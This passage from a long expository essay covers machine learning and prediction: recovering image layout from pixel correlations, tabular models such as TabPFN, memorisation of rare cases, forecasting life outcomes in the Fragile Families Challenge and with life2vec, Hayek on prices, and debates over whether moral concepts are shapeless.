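On shuffled photographs, the convolutional network did slightly worse than a fully connected network made of its own final layers, so wrongly assuming that neighbouring pixels are related was slightly worse than assuming nothing about them. Both networks still did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, because shuffled images of ships resemble each other more than they resemble shuffled images of frogs. Ivan also tried windows that sample pixels four places apart. With these, the convolutional network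 reached 62% on the shuffled photographs, probably because some related pixels now fell within the same window.

### Recovering the grid from correlations

A shuffle changes where pixels appear in the list but not how strongly any two of them correlate. In ordinary images, nearby pixels correlate more strongly than distant ones, so the correlations contain evidence of the original arrangement. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, turned each correlation ρ into a distance with the formula

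D = √(−ln |ρ|).

The absolute value is there because two pixels on either side of an edge may vary in opposite directions and still be neighbours.

The formula also works for four temperature sensors along a corridor, whose readings arrive in columns A to D in an unknown order:

| Pair | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| A and D | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| B and D | 0.80 | 0.47 |
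| A and B | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| C and D | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| B and C | 0.13 | 1.43 |

B and C are furthest apart, so they must be at the two ends. A is one step from C and two from B, while D is one step from B and two from C. The order along the corridor is therefore C, A, D, B. The reverse order fits equally well, because correlations contain no information about direction.

Le Roux and colleagues did this for 729 pixels, using 27 × 27 images of objects against cluttered backgrounds. At that scale the formula gives reliable distances only between close neighbours, so the researchers connected each pixel to its four nearest neighbours and measured longer distances along the shortest chain of connections. They then used a standard procedure to find the flat arrangement of pixels that best matched those distances. The typical error in a pixel's position was 9.25 pixel widths with 10 images, 1.68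 with 100 and 1.13 with 2,000.

Other researchers had conjectured that the layout of images was too hard for a learner to discover without help. Even 400 pixels have about 10^868 possible orders, so testing them all is infeasible. But 729 pixels form only 265,356 pairs, and each pair's correlation gives separate evidence about where the two pixels belong. The method needs pixels that vary, so Le Roux and colleagues had to leave out those near the border of the digit images, which are almost always white.

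*Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations* (2023) also reconstructed shuffled images from correlations between pixels. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) describes a method that restores shuffled digits without labels. On a scale where 1 is a perfect recovery, the method scored 0.995 for patches of 15 × 15 pixels and 0.947 for patches of 27 × 27. It worked nearly as well after the researchers scrambled the individual bits that encode the pixels, so it first had to identify which bits belonged together.

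Networks can also learn a layout during ordinary training. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares of, for example, 16 × 16 pixels and uses attention to combine information from all of them. Attention alone would treat the squares as an unordered set, so the designers gave each position its own list of adjustable, initially random numbers and added that list to the description of the square there. After training, nearby positions had similar lists, and so did positions in the same row or column, even though the designers had not given the network any information about the grid.

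The transformers had to learn the layout, so they needed more data than convolutional networks, which have it built in. With about 1.3 million training images, the transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks, and they did better only with much larger collections. The vision transformer still keeps part of the layout, since each square contains 256 neighbouring pixels. In 2024 Duy-Kien Nguyen and colleagues removed that part too by treating every pixel as a separate item. On small images, their transformers did slightly better than ones that used squares.

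### Tables have columns but no layout

The sensor method fails when there is no layout to find. If four columns all have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the formula puts every pair 1.10 apart, and four points can't all be equally far apart on a line or a sheet of paper. Real tables have unequal correlations, so a programmer could always draw some map of the columns, though it wouldn't make convolution useful. An edge means much the same thing anywhere in an image, but a low value next to a high one means something different for age and income than for income and number of children.

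For about two decades, the best methods for tables used decision trees. A decision tree splits the rows by one column, for example into people over and under 40, then splits each group by another column. It predicts the typical outcome of each final group. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each reducing the errors of those before it.

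In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree-based methods with four types of neural network on 45 tables, mostly with up to 10,000 training rows. They tried about 400 settings of each method on each table, and the tree-based methods outperformed the neural networks at every level of tuning. They then altered the tables to find out why.

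One cause was that the outcome could change abruptly between similar rows. When Grinsztajn and colleagues lightly smoothed the outcomes in the training data, so that similar rows had similar outcomes, the trees became much less accurate, but the networks' accuracy hardly changed. The networks had apparently not been learning the abrupt changes.

Uninformative columns were another cause of the gap between boosted trees and plain networks. The trees lost little accuracy when the researchers removed the least useful half of the columns. Removing uninformative columns narrowed the gap, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

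The third test rotated the data, which replaces the columns with mixtures of them. For instance, rotating age and income by 45 degrees gives one column proportional to their sum and another proportional to their difference. This loses no information, but a tree that could separate people over 40 with a single split now needs many splits to approximate the same boundary, which has become diagonal. After random rotations, the networks did better than the trees.

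Shuffling the columns of a table would have made no difference to either method, but mixing them together reversed the ranking. Tables therefore have structure, but a weaker kind than the spatial layout of an image. The order of the columns is arbitrary, but each column usually measures something meaningful, such as age or weight, and trees use this by splitting on one column at a time. A plain network has to learn which combinations of columns matter. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that for any learning algorithm unaffected by rotating the data, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

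### Pretraining on artificial tables

All these methods started from scratch on each new table. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) instead trained a transformer, TabPFN, on about 100 million artificial tables.

A program makes each table by first drawing a random diagram of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers into the starting points and passes them along the arrows, where small neural networks, decision trees and other functions transform them and add noise. Some points in the diagram become columns, and one becomes the outcome. The program then hides the outcomes of some rows, and the transformer learns to predict them.

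To use TabPFN on a real table, the user supplies the rows with known outcomes together with the new rows. TabPFN then predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without changing its weights. It relates each cell to the other cells in its row and then to those in its column, so the order of rows and columns does not matter.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification tables with up to 10,000 rows. On a scale from 0 for the worst method on each table to 1 for the best, it averaged 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest untuned tree method. TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds and beat methods tuned for four hours. It matched CatBoost with half the training rows, coped well with useless columns, and also performed best on the tables that Grinsztajn and colleagues had used.

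TabPFN contains no information about what "age" or "income" means. Its prior describes how tables are generated: a few causes affect several columns, outcomes can jump at a threshold, and some columns are irrelevant. The designers couldn't supply a layout, so they wrote a program that generates plausible tables, and the transformer learned this prior from those tables.

Other teams soon built similar models. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) report in *TabICLv2* that their untuned model, pretrained on artificial tables, beat a tuned version of TabPFN that had also trained on real ones. Another, TabFM, used hundreds of millions of artificial tables, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

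*Beyond IID* (2026) tested such models under harder conditions, on 142 tables with between 100 and a million training rows. At least one pretrained model matched or beat every conventional method on 70% of the tables. After adjustment for other differences, the pretrained models were more likely to fall behind when a table had more than 100,000 training rows or when the test covered groups absent from training, such as a new hospital or country. The benchmark's data preparation probably exaggerated the problem with groups, because one version of TabPFN improved substantially when that preparation was skipped.

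Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, released a stronger version in September 2026. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that it ranks first on both that benchmark and TabArena, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes as 51 tables selected from 1,053 candidates. On TabArena, its most accurate variant won 96% of comparisons with RealMLP, the best model without pretraining. RealMLP is a neural network, so trees no longer lead even among methods that start from scratch. Tuned neural networks without pretraining still did best on new groups, later time periods and very large tables, but TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on groups and time periods when the tables had no more than 100,000 rows. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods do as well as tabular foundation models on clinical predictions.

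### Why learners memorise rare cases

A learner that isn't given a layout can look for one in the data, as in Le Roux and colleagues' work, or use a prior from other data, as TabPFN does. If neither is enough, it has to store cases, which a random expansion like the fly's makes easier. TabPFN combines a prior with storage, since it also keeps information from every training row available when it predicts.

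Storing cases looks like a failure to learn, and textbooks often treat memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that accurate learning can depend on it. He defined how far a learner memorises an example as

P(correct on the example after training with it) − P(correct on it after training without it).

If a network labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when that photograph is in the training set and 10% of the time when it isn't, the value is 0.85. The network can rarely work out the label from the other photographs alone.

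Feldman considers categories that contain many kinds of case. "Bird" covers hundreds of species, each of which can appear close up, in foliage or in flight. A few kinds are common, but a long tail of rare ones together makes up a large share of all cases. If a learner can't predict the label of a kind it has never seen, it may have only a single example to rely on.

Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. The cost of refusing to memorise follows in four steps:

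1. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are the only example of their kind.
2. A kind that appeared exactly once will make up, on average, about one in 106,000 new cases.
3. Together, the 8,500 kinds will therefore make up about 8% of new cases.
4. With ten equally common labels, a learner that ignores these examples will guess correctly a tenth of the time, so it loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

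Even the best learner would get about 15% of new cases wrong, because 17% belong to kinds that never appeared in training and it can only guess their labels. A learner that did not memorise single examples would get about 22% wrong. If there were only 100 equally common kinds, each would appear about 500 times in training, and memorising single examples would not help.

Some of the 8,500 examples will be of kinds that never recur. But the learner can't tell from one example whether its kind is uncommon or extremely rare, so it has to memorise the useless examples along with the useful ones. These can include examples with the wrong label.

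The calculation assumes that kinds have nothing in common that would help predict their labels, which is only partly true of real photographs. Feldman and Zhang (2020) therefore tested the idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training thousands of networks on random 70% samples of image collections. For each training image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 888 test images whose classification depended noticeably on particular memorised training images, including 774 that depended on just one.

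Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images responsible, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Accuracy fell from 72% to 45% on the 888 test images and from 76.1% to 73.5% overall. The strongest effects usually came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are an accident of how people assembled the collection. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those involved images that looked alike but weren't from the same series.

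Memorisation can also do harm. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image an extra random label and tested whether a simple readout could recover it from a network's final internal description of the image. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, the readout recovered about 70% of these labels. They then penalised the network for making the labels recoverable. Accuracy on new images rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images per class. In a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, the penalised network could no longer recognise the rare ones.

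This fits Feldman's account, in which memorising matters most where examples are scarce. But Becker and colleagues found that the penalty had partly moved memorisation to earlier layers, and that the gain on ImageNet disappeared when they penalised every layer, so the gain doesn't show that the network could do without memorisation.

A stored case usually helps only with new cases that resemble it, but some networks can combine several stored cases. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add the numbers represented by three images. Some of the images were unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once in training. Networks that processed the images separately and then combined the results could handle sums with two of these characters if they had memorised the training data. Networks that processed all three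 images as one picture did much worse.

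## Predicting the course of people's lives

A survey that follows the same families for years produces a large table, with a row for each family and a column for each question. Social scientists have used such tables to test how well they can predict what happens to people later, and the predictions have mostly been poor. This might mean that human lives do not abstract well, but poor predictions can have other causes.

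### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study follows children born in large US cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers surveyed the families when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's vocabulary and other skills, and made notes on the home and neighbourhood.

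*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes a prediction contest that used data from a study that followed children from birth. The organisers could hold a fair contest because, in 2017, they had not yet released the answers collected when the children were 15. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age 9, and the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. They had to predict six outcomes for the others: the child's school grades, the child's grit (persistence), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams and scored them on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

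The score was R², which compares a model's errors with those from predicting the training average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the average).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the training average has an R² of 0. Suppose the average grade in the training data is 3.0, and four new children have grades of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. Predicting 3.0 for all of them gives squared errors of 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, a total of 2.5. A model that predicts 2.9, 2.95, 3.05 and 3.1 is on the correct side of the average every time, but its squared errors still add up to 2.025. Its R² is 1 − 2.025/2.5 = 0.19.

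The best of the 160 entries for grades also scored 0.19. At that score, the typical error is only about 10% smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone, because √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9. The best entry for material hardship scored about 0.2, and the best entries for the other four outcomes scored about 0.05.

These entries were only slightly better than a regression with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The regression beat many of the entries. The teams used very different methods, but for every outcome even the two least similar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The teams tended to make poor predictions for the same families, especially those with unusual outcomes.

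In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organisers had happened to choose six unusually unpredictable outcomes. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the child ate breakfast, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure usually predicted little better than a very simple one. Cantrell and colleagues used only methods that were common in established software when they began, so newer methods such as TabPFN might do better.

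### What interviews with forty families added

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They chose many of the children because their grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The main interviewer for each family did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

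Lundberg and colleagues divide the average squared error into two parts. Imagine three children whose families gave identical answers to every question, but whose grades are 2, 3 and 4. A model has to make the same prediction for all three. The best choice is their average, 3, which leaves an average squared error of 2/3. This part is the irreducible error. A model that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 11/12, which is the same 2/3 plus (3 − 2.5)² = 1/4. The extra quarter is the learning error. In general,

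average squared error = variance among people with identical data + (prediction − average of those people)²,

with both terms on the right averaged over the population.

The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. The first is events after the last measurement. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died after she was 9, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade of 3.15 but reported 1.75, because during the term measured he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

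The second source is facts that the survey could have recorded but didn't. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents gave her a home. The third is coarse measurement. Hennessey chose "not very close", the lowest of four options, to describe her relationship with her mother. That answer could mean mild distance or, as in her case, physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

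"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible with these data. A question about neighbours would have distinguished Lola from children with otherwise identical answers, and a survey at age 14 would have recorded the death of Bella's father.

Learning error arises because there are few families compared with the number of ways they can differ. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and allowed only pairs to interact, a model would have 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,500 parameters to estimate from 2,121 training families. Surveying more families would reduce this error but not the irreducible error. Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error, but the model would then have more to learn. Lundberg and colleagues expect exceptions where a few quantities connect the past to the outcome, as when a person's earlier result predicts a later one, or where the forecast covers only a day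 or so.

The interviews can't show how much of the error came from each source. They also rely on hindsight. Bella's story makes her low grades understandable, but other children who lose a parent keep their grades up, so knowing about the death might have improved the prediction only a little.

### What life2vec's 79% compares

One possible remedy is to replace surveys with government records, which cover far more people. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) used Danish records of jobs, incomes, addresses and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015. Its model, life2vec, is a transformer that treats a life as a text. Each record becomes a short sentence of code words, such as an industry, a town, an income band and a job title, along with the date and the person's age. The model first learned to fill in hidden words and to recognise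 whether events were in the right order. The researchers then trained it to predict whether a person aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016.

In the first stage of training, life2vec arranged 100 income bands from lowest to highest, even though it received them as arbitrary symbols. It also placed diagnoses from the same chapter of the medical classification close together.

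News reports described the model as more than 78% accurate at predicting death. The figure is a balanced accuracy: the share of deaths the model predicts correctly, averaged with the share of survivals it predicts correctly, and adjusted for people whose fate is unknown. Someone who predicts that everybody will survive gets all the survivals and none of the deaths right, and so scores 50%, although almost every individual prediction is correct. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* gives these scores:

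| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicting that everyone survives | 50.0% |
| Life tables (death rates by age and sex) | 55.5% |
| Logistic regression | 63.9% |
| Plain neural network | 76.8% |
| Recurrent neural network | 77.8% |
| life2vec | 78.8% |

Most of the improvement over life tables came from methods simpler than life2vec. Life2vec had a clearer lead over the recurrent network on another measure, a correlation between predictions and outcomes, where it scored 0.41 and the network scored 0.37.

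A model with a balanced accuracy of 79% can still produce many false alarms. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people die within four years, and a model classifies 79% of the deaths and 79% of the survivals correctly. It flags 158 people who die and 2,058 who survive, so only about 7% of those it flags die. Predicting that everyone survives would be correct for 98% of people, compared with 79% for the model. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, several outside researchers, including Salganik, say they found the result hard to interpret for similar reasons.

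Savcisens and colleagues presented their results, in contrast to the Challenge's, as evidence that accurate individual predictions are possible. But the two projects used different scores. If a forecaster in the example above gave each flagged person a 7.1% chance of dying and everyone else a 0.5% chance, the forecasts would have an R² of only about 0.04, slightly below the best Challenge entries for eviction and job loss. The graded probabilities that life2vec produces would probably score somewhat higher. By the same arithmetic, the Challenge's low scores for yes-or-no outcomes are weaker evidence of poor prediction than they look. Only 6% of the training families had been evicted, while 21% of caregivers had lost a job. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that such differences make R² hard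 to compare across outcomes.

### Births, registers and language models

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that compared predictions from survey and register data. Using data up to 2020, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some trained models on a detailed survey with known outcomes for 987 people, while others trained them on government register data for about four million people.

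The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of people predicted to have a child who did) with recall (the share of people who had a child whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the register model, which had thousands of times as much data.

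The survey's main advantage was a question about whether and when people intended to have children. A regression on that answer alone scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed the question from two of the best models, the models' scores fell substantially, and none of the other variables made up for the loss.

Newer methods did not improve predictions from the registers. An ensemble of decision trees won, while a version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model each scored 0.57. One team converted people's records into plain-text biographies for use with language models. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) describes how the team produced more than 100 million of these, each about three pages long, for four million people.

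Language models have done better on a smaller dataset. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given a history that stopped at a random point, the model correctly predicted the type of the next event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for boosted trees. It was much better at timing, and got both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the trees. The model had already learned from ordinary text how apprenticeships relate to certificates, so it did not have to learn this from the survey.

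The model's mistakes suggest that lives are regular where institutions fix the order of events, as in schooling and military service. When the researchers inserted a false event into a history, the model nearly always found it if it concerned either of these. False marriages and divorces were the hardest to find.

Language models can also imitate people's answers to surveys, which is a different task from forecasting events. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. It reproduced each person's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But in 19 studies that Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported in 2025, models given detailed information about individuals matched their answers with 75% accuracy, no better than models given only demographics. The correlation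 with actual answers was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high even when the correlation is low because many people give similar answers, so a model can often be right with little information about the individual.

### Poor prediction and missing structure

A small summary only has to keep the information in a system's full state that helps predict things far away, and there may be very little of it. In the extreme case of a radioactive atom, the decay rate is a complete summary because no further detail would improve a forecast, yet nobody can predict when the atom will decay. Poor prediction is therefore evidence against a small summary only if other explanations fail.

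| Source of error | Can a small summary exist? | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Yes, one that gives the odds | Identical starting points lead to different outcomes |
| Unmeasured causes | Yes, but the data lack it | One or two new measurements improve predictions sharply |
| Too few cases | Yes, but the learner has not found it | Predictions keep improving with more cases |
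| Many small interacting causes | Perhaps not | Every short list of measurements does much worse than a long one, given enough cases |

Chance is the hardest to isolate, because nobody can live the same life twice. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts created several copies of the same music market. They divided more than 14,000 website visitors among separate "worlds", where people could see how often others in their world had downloaded each of 48 songs. Different songs became hits in different worlds, and since every world had the same songs, no measurement of the songs alone could have predicted these differences.

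To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated couples with fixed plans and let conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure vary at random, at rates taken from medical research. A model given everyone's plans reached an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 on data like the survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. These kinds of chance explain part of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect score. The simulation leaves out chance in meeting a partner or losing a job, which could account for more of the gap.

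The intention to have a child is an example of a cause that can go unmeasured. Many things influence whether people plan to have a child, and their answer to one survey question about the plan captures much of the combined effect. Registers don't record this answer, so a researcher who had only registers might wrongly conclude that births depend on thousands of details. The plan doesn't capture all the useful information, because the best survey model predicted births better than the plan alone did.

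To test for a shortage of cases, researchers can train the same model on samples of increasing size. The register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 people, and the survey model very little beyond about 1,000. More cases are therefore unlikely to reveal many more patterns of the kinds these models can find, but there may be other patterns that take far more data to learn. If an outcome depended on 20 yes-or-no circumstances in no regular way, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and a learner would need to see nearly all of them. Its scores could stay flat over a wide range of sample sizes before they rose.

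Abstraction is still possible when an outcome has many small causes, provided their effects add up. A single weighted total then contains everything relevant to that outcome, even if it takes a thousand measurements to calculate. A small summary is impossible only if the causes interact so irregularly that a few totals can't replace the details, and if those details also affect many things beyond that outcome.

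None of these studies demonstrates interactions of that kind. In the Challenge, four variables predicted outcomes nearly as well as 12,942. If irregular interactions mattered and the models could detect them, the additional variables should have helped more. But the models were trained on only 2,121 families, so they could hardly have detected subtle interactions. The low scores could mean that the life course has a small summary and a great deal of chance, or that it has no small summary.

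A decisive study would need millions of people and richer measurements than registers contain. Researchers could then add measurements in order of usefulness and see whether prediction scores level off after a few or keep rising over hundreds. They could also check whether the same few quantities predict many outcomes, such as health, income and marriage. If each outcome needed different quantities, summarizing a person could take many of them, even if each outcome needed only a few.

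### What a price passes on

Markets depend on the circumstances and decisions of millions of people, yet one number, the price, can sum up much of what a distant buyer needs to know. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes this argument using the example of tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, it becomes scarcer for everyone else and its price rises. Users of tin then economise and makers of substitutes expand, though most of them don't know what happened.

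Suppose a manufacturer can switch from tin to another material at an extra cost of £28 for each kilogram of tin saved. Tin is the cheaper choice at £25 per kilogram, but switching is cheaper if the price rises to £30, whatever the reason for the rise. In the notation used for the gear, X is the state of all the mines and factories, f(X) is the price, and Y is the manufacturer's decision. The condition P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) holds automatically if the manufacturer sees only the price. Hayek made the stronger claim that, for this kind of decision, a manufacturer who also knew the state of the mines and factories would have little reason to choose differently.

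A price, like a resistor's rated resistance, is a useful summary partly because people have arranged for it to be one. Tin trades in standard grades under enforceable contracts, so a buyer doesn't need to know which mine a bar came from. Where quality varies and buyers can't check it, as with used cars, the price alone is a poor guide.

A price also leaves out things that matter for other decisions. A strike that will end in a month and the exhaustion of a large mine can raise today's price by the same amount, but a manufacturer deciding whether to build a new factory needs to know which one caused the rise. Futures markets help by setting a separate price for each delivery date. The price also omits harm to people outside the trade, such as those living downstream of the mine, unless a tax or a court makes the seller pay for it. And it combines how much buyers want something with how much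 money they have, so a high price for a medicine doesn't show who needs it most.

In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected everything traders could find out, nobody would profit from paying to find it out, and the information would never reach prices. Some traders must therefore know things that prices do not yet fully reflect.

Prices are nonetheless hard to forecast, partly because they summarise the available information so well. Once traders have acted on what they know, prices move mainly in response to news, which traders cannot know in advance. The more completely today's price reflects the available information, the less that information helps predict tomorrow's change.

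## Whether moral concepts follow a pattern that can be learned

A moral verdict, like a price, summarizes many facts. Someone who hears that a man was cruel to his brother learns something useful about the man without knowing what he did. People also apply "cruel" to acts unlike any they have seen, and they often agree. Philosophers disagree about whether cruel acts share a pattern in the non-moral facts that makes this possible. If there is such a pattern, even a learner very different from us could pick it up from examples. Otherwise, it is unclear how such a learner could judge new cases.

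### What an outsider would miss

Imagine an outsider who can observe every non-moral fact about human life, including who did what, who was hurt and how badly, but who lacks the concept of cruelty. We give the outsider a long list of cruel acts. It includes a beating, a joke about a child's stammer and a promise made with the intention of breaking it. It leaves out a dentist's drilling, which hurt more than the joke. The outsider then has to say which new acts belong on the list.

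The shapelessness thesis holds that the things a moral word applies to share no pattern that anyone could state in non-moral terms. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, traces the idea to a 1981 argument by John McDowell and its usual name to Simon Blackburn. McDowell argued that, however long a list of acts the word applies to, there may be no way to group exactly those acts in non-moral terms, and that seeing why they belong together may require already understanding the word.

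Shapelessness does not make morality arbitrary. McDowell's argument allows for supervenience, the principle that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If one act is cruel, an exact copy of it in the same circumstances is cruel too. A complete list of cruel acts could therefore exist, but the acts on it might share no non-moral pattern.

McDowell argues in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that no set of rules captures a mature moral outlook. However carefully people wrote down their moral views as rules, cases would turn up in which applying the rules mechanically seemed wrong to them. His main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right, even if respecting it will upset someone else. A person has to recognise such cases to be truly kind, so kindness depends on a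 sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, on the other virtues. McDowell concludes that a good person has a single complex sensitivity, which works more like perception than like deduction from rules.

An answer that people perceive at a glance may still follow from a rule. People can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, although grammar has rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports this reply from generalists, who hold that morality rests on principles.

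Väyrynen also distinguishes shapelessness from complexity. If cruel acts followed a non-moral pattern too complicated for anyone to put into words, they would still have a shape. He finds no direct argument in the literature that moral words are shapeless in the strict sense. McDowell argued only that supervenience allows this, and the strongest claim Väyrynen found anyone explicitly defending was that moral words may be shapeless for all we know. Shapelessness would not necessarily be unique to morality either, since the states that count as pain in different animals may have nothing in common that a physiologist could state without using psychological terms.

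### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, denies that moral thought depends on principles. His argument rests on the holism of reasons, the claim that a fact can count in favour of something in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he begins with reasons for belief. If an object looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you believe that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe the object is blue.

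Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. A promise is normally a reason to do what you promised, but perhaps not if you promised to break your next three promises. Being considerate normally counts in an act's favour, but not when the considerate act is wiping the brow of a torturer at work.

The entry on particularism and generalism describes how the rest of a situation can change a reason, using the example of a funny remark:

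- An enabler lets the fact count. The humour is a reason to make the remark only if the audience will appreciate it.
- A defeater stops the fact from counting, as when the remark would also be offensive.
- An intensifier makes the fact count for more, as when the mood is needlessly sombre.

Defeating a reason is different from outweighing it. If offence only outweighed humour, a funny enough remark would still be worth making, but if offence defeats humour, making the remark funnier doesn't help. McDowell similarly claims that when a situation calls for courage, the danger gives the courageous person no reason to run away, not even one that the benefits outweigh.

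Holism contradicts the view that W. D. Ross set out in 1930. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and held that each always counts in the same direction, though another duty may outweigh it. A defender of Ross can build the exceptions into the principle, so that the reason to act becomes that you promised, that the promised act is not immoral, that nobody forced you to promise, and so on. Dancy objects that the result is no longer a reason. People don't keep a promise on the grounds that nobody forced them to make it. The absence of duress only allows the promise to count. The objection is strong as a claim about what reasons are, but it doesn't affect prediction. If the list of exceptions ends, a learner can use it to predict when promises count, whether or not the exceptions are part of the reason.

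Holism alone does not establish shapelessness, because the way a reason counts could vary between cases in a regular pattern, as it does according to some traditional theories. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the moral law permits the act, and otherwise counts for nothing. The inference from shapelessness to holism is stronger. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that anyone who accepts shapelessness must also accept a radical holism and particularism.

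### The argument that there must be a pattern

The most direct attack on shapelessness concerns learning. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from the way verdicts follow non-moral information. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and judge it right. Later still we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

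1. Two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way.
2. People learn moral words from a finite number of examples.
3. They then apply the words to new cases, and other speakers can understand and dispute what they say.
4. Nobody can extend a word from old cases to new ones unless the cases have something in common that a learner can pick up.
5. What people pick up has to show in the non-moral facts, because those facts are what they learn about an act before they judge it.

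It follows that the acts we call right must share a pattern in their non-moral features, and so are not shapeless. This conclusion is compatible with holism. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, as long as these changes follow a pattern.

Most particularists accept supervenience and agree that people learn moral words from examples. Their answers concern the last two steps.

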